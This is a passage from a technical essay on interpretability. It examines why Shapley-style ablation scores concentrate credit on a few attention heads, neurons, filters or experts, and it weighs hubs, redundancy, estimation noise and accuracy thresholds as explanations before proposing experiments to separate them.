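The opposing argument is that randomly removing only a small share of components hides redundancy. GPT-2-small's backup heads matter mainly when the three name mover heads are off. If each head is kept with probability 0.95, all three are off in about one of every 8,000 sampled networks, compared with one in eight when the probability is 0.5. A researcher who samples only near-intact networks will therefore almost never see the backups take over.

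*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from the language model Llama-1B. Zero-ablating one group of heads, labelled "near-zero", lowered accuracy by only 3.8%. Yet with only those heads on, the model kept 44% of its original accuracy. This may mean that the group can do work that other heads normally do, but the paper notes that such results can also come from removing heads that interfere.

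Conditional co-ablation avoids much of this conflict, but it requires knowing which group to remove. A researcher who doesn't know the group can compare bᵢ(t) at two or more keep probabilities. In the example with thirteen components, as t falls, the score of each member of the pair rises because its substitute is missing more often, while the score of each of the ten falls because its partners are missing more often. The comparison is useful only at keep probabilities where the network still works, since every score falls towards zero once the network fails. In Inception-v3 the lowest such probability is close to 0.9, where a filter with one perfect substitute would still show only a tenth of its importance.

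## Why a few components dominate scores when ablation finds the work spread out

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values drops Inception-v3's accuracy to chance, but removing 20 random filters does not change it. Results like this suggest that a few components account for nearly all of a network's performance. Many ablation studies, mostly of attention heads, instead describe performance as spread over components that the network can largely do without or replace.

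### Evidence that the work is spread out

This view goes back to two head-pruning studies from 2019, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews. Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models. Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate and penalised open gates during training, so that the model would rely on fewer heads. Both groups found that most heads could be removed without catastrophic damage, even though some heads had specialised, recognisable functions.

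Recent studies of larger models report similar results. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and ablated 31% of the heads in the smallest of three versions and 40% in the largest because those heads were making the model's image representations worse. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several findings that language models can lose or skip later layers without catastrophic damage. It attributes part of the redundancy to heads that direct unneeded attention to the start-of-text marker.

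*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found extensive duplication between heads' query, key and value vectors. In models such as Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, a weighted sum of the vectors from two to five other heads, usually in the same layer, often closely approximated a head's own. With five reference heads, the sums accounted for about 76% of the variation in key vectors on web text. The duplication was incomplete, since storing half as many key and value vectors and reconstructing the rest lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 to 5.5 points in Qwen3-32B and Falcon3-10B, and by more in Llama-3.1 8B.

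Chen and colleagues found two small sets of connections in GPT-2 that can each do the name task alone. When they removed one set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The remaining connections still included more than 90% of the other set. So even if removing a small set breaks a task, the rest of the network may contain most of another set that could do it.

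Several explanations could reconcile such findings with very uneven scores, and more than one can apply to the same network. The high-scoring components may really be hubs. The index may exaggerate their lead, or the estimates may be too coarse to detect small contributions. Ablating one component at a time may also miss redundancy. Finally, accuracy changes abruptly, which may make some components look decisive.

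### Components that really are hubs

At least one attention head in Llama-3.1-8B is nearly a hub in the strict sense. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* zero-ablated a single head in the second layer, one of 1,024 in the model. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to about 1% on grade-school word problems and to zero on two programming tests. The ablated model repeated sentences or wrote the same function regardless of the question. But it produced swear words and rhymes as well as before, so even this head is a hub only for some tasks.

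The same paper identified heads that matter mainly for one task, such as arithmetic. Keeping those heads but removing most of the others led to poor performance. The model therefore needs both a few particular heads and much of the rest.

Some neurons are just as critical. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal causes collapse. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their outputs changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one at a time, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons, and in a model with 72 billion parameters it took three out of more than a billion. In each of the three largest models they tested on benchmarks, removing the critical neurons reduced all seven scores to zero, while removing up to 1,000 random neurons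 raised perplexity only gradually.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports similar "keystone" neurons and tests whether they stand out only because they belong to important parts of the model. Ablating the same number of random neurons within each type of module did much less damage. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 whose removal makes the models produce repetitive text and lose the ability to reason. The same experts stood out whether the input was ordinary text, mathematics or code.

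Concentration can vary widely between models of similar size. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compared two models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing five neurons, but InstructBLIP-vicuna-7b collapsed only after losing at least 1,200.

These experiments prove that a network needs a few components, but not that it can manage without the rest. Comparing the removal of three critical neurons with the removal of three random ones, or even 1,000, is weak evidence of what would happen if millions of ordinary neurons were removed. Dixit and colleagues tested both claims in their digit classifiers. In the regularised networks, they could remove all the low-scoring neurons without loss, so the work there really is concentrated.

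### How the index magnifies hubs

Suppose a network has h hubs and a large group of weak components, and it works only if every hub and at least 90% of the weak group are on. A component's Shapley value is the probability that its removal is the one that breaks the network when components are removed from the intact network one at a time in random order.

The weak group gets the credit only if it loses more than a tenth of its members before any hub goes. By that point each hub has had about a 10% chance of removal, so all h of them survive with probability 0.9ʰ. The hubs' total share of the credit is therefore

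1 − 0.9ʰ.

Averaging over keep probabilities gives the same answer. A hub matters only when the other h − 1 hubs are on and t is above 0.9, so its Shapley value is

∫ tʰ⁻¹ dt from 0.9 to 1 = (1 − 0.9ʰ)/h.

| Number of hubs | Hubs' total share | Weak group's total share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 96% | 4% |

The network has 30 hubs and 17,186 weak components, for a total equal to the number of filters in Inception-v3. Each hub scores about 0.032 and each weak component about 0.0000025, a ratio of roughly 13,000 to 1. Yet removing 1,719 weak components, just over a tenth of them, makes the network fail, as does removing one hub.

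The individual scores make sense, because losing one hub makes the network fail and losing one weak component usually changes nothing. The hubs' combined share is 96% because a random order has 30 separate chances to hit a hub early, so it doesn't measure the proportion of the work they do. If a researcher always switches the 30 hubs on and off together, as a single component, their share drops to 10%, although the network is the same.

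The hubs' share of the credit also depends on how much of the weak group the network needs. Thirty hubs get 26% of the credit if the network needs 99% of the weak group, and practically all of the credit if it needs half.

Magnification can occur even when performance rises gradually instead of jumping at a quota. Suppose performance is zero unless all 30 hubs are on, and is then proportional to the number of weak components that are on. A weak component adds to performance only if it joins after every hub, which happens in one of every 31 orders. The hubs together therefore get 30/31 of the credit, or about 97%.

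Plain Banzhaf values can magnify a single strong component's score even more, as in the earlier example with 901 components. In the game with 30 hubs, however, the network almost never works when a coin flip decides whether to keep each component, so every component scores close to zero.

### Scores too small to measure

Ghorbani and Zou stopped sampling once they had separated the top 100 filters from the rest to within a tolerance of 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If 17,216 filters shared 74% accuracy equally, each would score about 0.00004, so a filter with twice the average score would still be within the tolerance of zero.

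The measurements were also too coarse for such small scores. Each random order used 128 images, so one changed answer moved accuracy by 0.0078, about 180 times the average score. There were 3,000 orders, and each usually stopped before 1,500 filters had been removed, so any given filter was removed in fewer than a tenth of them. If removing a filter typically changed one answer, for better or worse, the standard error of its score would be about 0.00004, as large as the average score. The error would be larger for most filters, because the algorithm stopped sampling them early.

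Many tiny scores can add up to a large total. If the 17,116 filters outside the top 100 averaged 0.00002, a fifth of the tolerance, they would together account for 34 of the 74 points. Ghorbani and Zou describe the values outside the influential few as close to zero, which can be true of each of those filters even if together they account for nearly half of the credit.

Their test on SqueezeNet counts against this explanation, because the fast estimates would be unlikely to agree so closely with much fuller sampling if most of the small scores were noise. But SqueezeNet is an easier case, because its 98% accuracy divided evenly among its filters is 0.00033 per filter, more than three times the tolerance. If we count only the accuracy lost before truncation at 60%, the average is still 0.00013, compared with about 0.00003 for Inception-v3 with truncation at 20%.

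Other estimation methods also inflate the highest scores. Fekete and Bjerva stopped sampling an attention head once they knew whether its value was positive or negative. This finds helpful heads efficiently, but sampling ends sooner when a head's early contributions happen to be large, which tends to exaggerate its score.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* assumes that only a few heads matter for each task. To find the heads for word problems in Llama-3.1-8B, it measured 100 networks, each with 2% of its heads off, so each head was off about twice. It then fitted a LASSO regression, which sets small slopes to zero. Two heads accounted for most of the damage. The ranking below them was unstable. Even with 300 networks, on average fewer than three of the top ten heads were also in the top ten by single ablation. The method can find strong heads with little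 computation, but it cannot show that the others have little joint effect.

### Redundancy that single ablation misses

Sometimes the scores are right and single ablation is wrong. Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical neurons they had found in each of two small Llama models.

| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
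| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

All four neurons look useless when tested one at a time. The group as a whole is a hub, although no single neuron is. Qin and colleagues call this cooperation, but by the definition used earlier it is redundancy, because any one of the four nearly makes up for the loss of the other three.

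These results are enough to calculate both indices if the four neurons are the only players and everything else stays on. Damage here is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which perplexity rises, so a tenfold rise counts as 1. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing all four neurons does 4.95 units of damage. Each neuron has a Shapley value of about 1.2 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.65, but a single-ablation score of at most 0.013. The four neurons correctly rank as important on both indices. GPT-2-small's name movers and their backup heads show the same effect on a smaller scale.

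Redundancy explains why ablating one component at a time has so little effect, but it explains concentrated scores only when the redundant group is small. If 1,000 components could each do the same job, each one's Shapley value would be a thousandth of the group's contribution, so none would stand out.

### Accuracy and sudden failure

Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong, so it can give all the credit to whichever component changes whether the answer is right. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while removing its three critical neurons one after another.

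| Critical neurons removed | Probability of "Paris" | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.738 | Paris |
| Two | 0.457 | Paris |
| Three | 0.000005 | Another word |

Removing the second neuron leaves accuracy unchanged, while removing the third reduces it to zero. These removals lower the probability by 0.28 and 0.46, respectively. They lower its natural logarithm by 0.48 and 11.4, and the gap is wide again because logarithms magnify changes in tiny probabilities. The choice of continuous measure therefore determines whether the imbalance shrinks or mostly remains.

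The margin between two logits is often a better choice because heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct effects on the margin roughly add up. Suppose one component supplies 40% of the margin and very many small ones supply the rest. Its Shapley share of the margin is 40%. If the network answers correctly whenever at least half of the margin is present, the component's share of accuracy is 67%, by the oceanic formula from the earlier section. With the same threshold, a component that supplies 10% of the margin gets 11% of the credit for accuracy. The threshold therefore changes Shapley shares substantially only for large components.

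Averaging over many inputs weakens the effect further. Borderline images are misclassified after less damage than easy ones, so average accuracy falls more gradually than the result for any single image. Accuracy is most likely to exaggerate a component's importance when a test uses few inputs, or inputs that all fail at about the same level of damage.

### What random removal can show

Inception-v3 fails after losing a random tenth of its filters. That tenth includes about a tenth of any hubs, so the loss of hubs could explain the failure even if the network doesn't need at least 90% of its ordinary filters. If there are 30 hubs, a random tenth of the filters contains three on average and contains none only 4% of the time.

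Three imaginary networks illustrate the problem. The first has 30 hubs and many idle components. The second has 30 hubs and also needs 90% of its weak components. The third has no hubs, and its performance is the fraction of components left on, raised to the 30th power. The table gives each network's average performance after random removals, as a percentage of its intact performance.

| Network | 2% removed | 5% removed | 9% removed | 11% removed | Hubs' Shapley share |
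|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hubs, rest idle | 55% | 21% | 6% | 3% | 100% |
| 30 hubs and a 90% quota | 55% | 21% | 6% | 0% | 96% |
| No hubs | 55% | 21% | 6% | 3% | 0% |

The average curves are almost identical, although the hubs' share of the credit ranges from nothing to everything. The cases are easier to tell apart in individual removal orders. With strict hubs, performance collapses suddenly at an unpredictable point in each order, while without hubs it declines smoothly and in the same way in every order. Real filters probably fall somewhere in between, since Inception-v3 still classifies 38% of images correctly after losing its ten highest-scoring filters.

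That 38% suggests that the rest of Inception-v3 matters too. A random tenth of its filters contains, on average, only one of the top 10 and three of the top 30. Losing those three seems unlikely to do more damage than losing the entire top 10, yet removing a random tenth destroys the network's performance. Much of that damage probably comes from losing the other 1,700 or so filters. This inference combines two separate experiments, and some of those 1,700 filters may have fairly high scores.

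### Removing the low-scoring components

A more direct test is to remove the lowest-scoring components and leave the top ones on. When Ghorbani and Zou did this to a SqueezeNet they had trained with dropout, it could lose almost half of its 2,976 filters. It failed with about 1,500 still on, including all the highest-scoring ones, so it depended on more than its top 30 filters. They mention this tolerance only for the dropout network, which suggests that the one trained without dropout failed sooner.

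This is good evidence that many low-scoring filters matter together, as the weak group does in the game with hubs and a quota. However, replacing more than 1,000 outputs with their averages may itself disrupt a network, so the network could need fewer filters than this result suggests.

Dropout also provides a test for hubs. At any training step, it disabled about 15 of the filters that ended up in the top 30, so the network had to learn to work without any particular one. The scores clustered more tightly around zero than in the ordinary network, and removing the top filters did less damage, but removing the top 30 together could still destroy the network's performance.

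Ghorbani and Zou conclude that a small number of critical filters remain. The filters might instead form a redundant group, like the four neurons in the small Llama models, and matter only when most of them are removed at once. Ablating each of the 30 filters separately would help decide between these possibilities.

The evidence from Mixtral is more mixed. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts, about a quarter of the total, lowered accuracy by 14%, and the first five removals accounted for about 4%. The low-scoring experts therefore have modest value together, and these removals showed no sign of the sudden drop in accuracy that a quota would produce.

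This conclusion is limited because Dixit and colleagues scored the experts on plain arithmetic, and some low-scoring experts may have helped with reading the word problems. The experiment also lacked a comparison with 70 random experts, which would show how much of the model's resilience came from keeping the high-scoring ones.

### Checks that tell the explanations apart

The most informative experiment would ablate random tenths of a network while sparing its top components. In Inception-v3, a researcher could protect the top 100 filters and ablate a random 1,712 of the other 17,116, repeating this many times. If accuracy depends almost entirely on the top filters, it should stay close to 74%. If it also depends on most of the others, it should fall almost as far as it does when the top filters can be removed too. Repeating the test with 500 protected filters would show whether the drop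 comes from filters just below the top 100.

Researchers should also report the tail's total share, which is the combined credit of the components outside the top group. They can calculate it without scoring each of those components precisely, by subtracting the top group's total from the average performance lost per order. If the tail's total is large, focusing on the top scores has hidden much of the credit. The tail may still be necessary even if its total is small. In the game with 30 hubs, the weak group gets only 4% of the credit, but the network fails without it.

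Varying the keep probability can reveal such a group. In that game, with 17,186 weak components, the hubs get practically all the credit at t = 0.95. At t = 0.9 they get only about 9%, because the number of weak components left on is close to the quota. If the weak components were idle, the hubs would get all the credit at both settings. A real network's tipping point is unknown, so the researcher would need to test several keep probabilities near the point where performance collapses.

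Repeating the scoring with the logit margin instead of accuracy would show how much of the dominance comes from using accuracy. Both measures can be recorded from the same ablated networks, so this takes almost no extra computation. If the top components' share falls sharply under the margin, using accuracy exaggerated their importance. If their share hardly changes, they may be hubs, or the index may be exaggerating their importance. The ablations of random tenths that leave these components intact would help show which.
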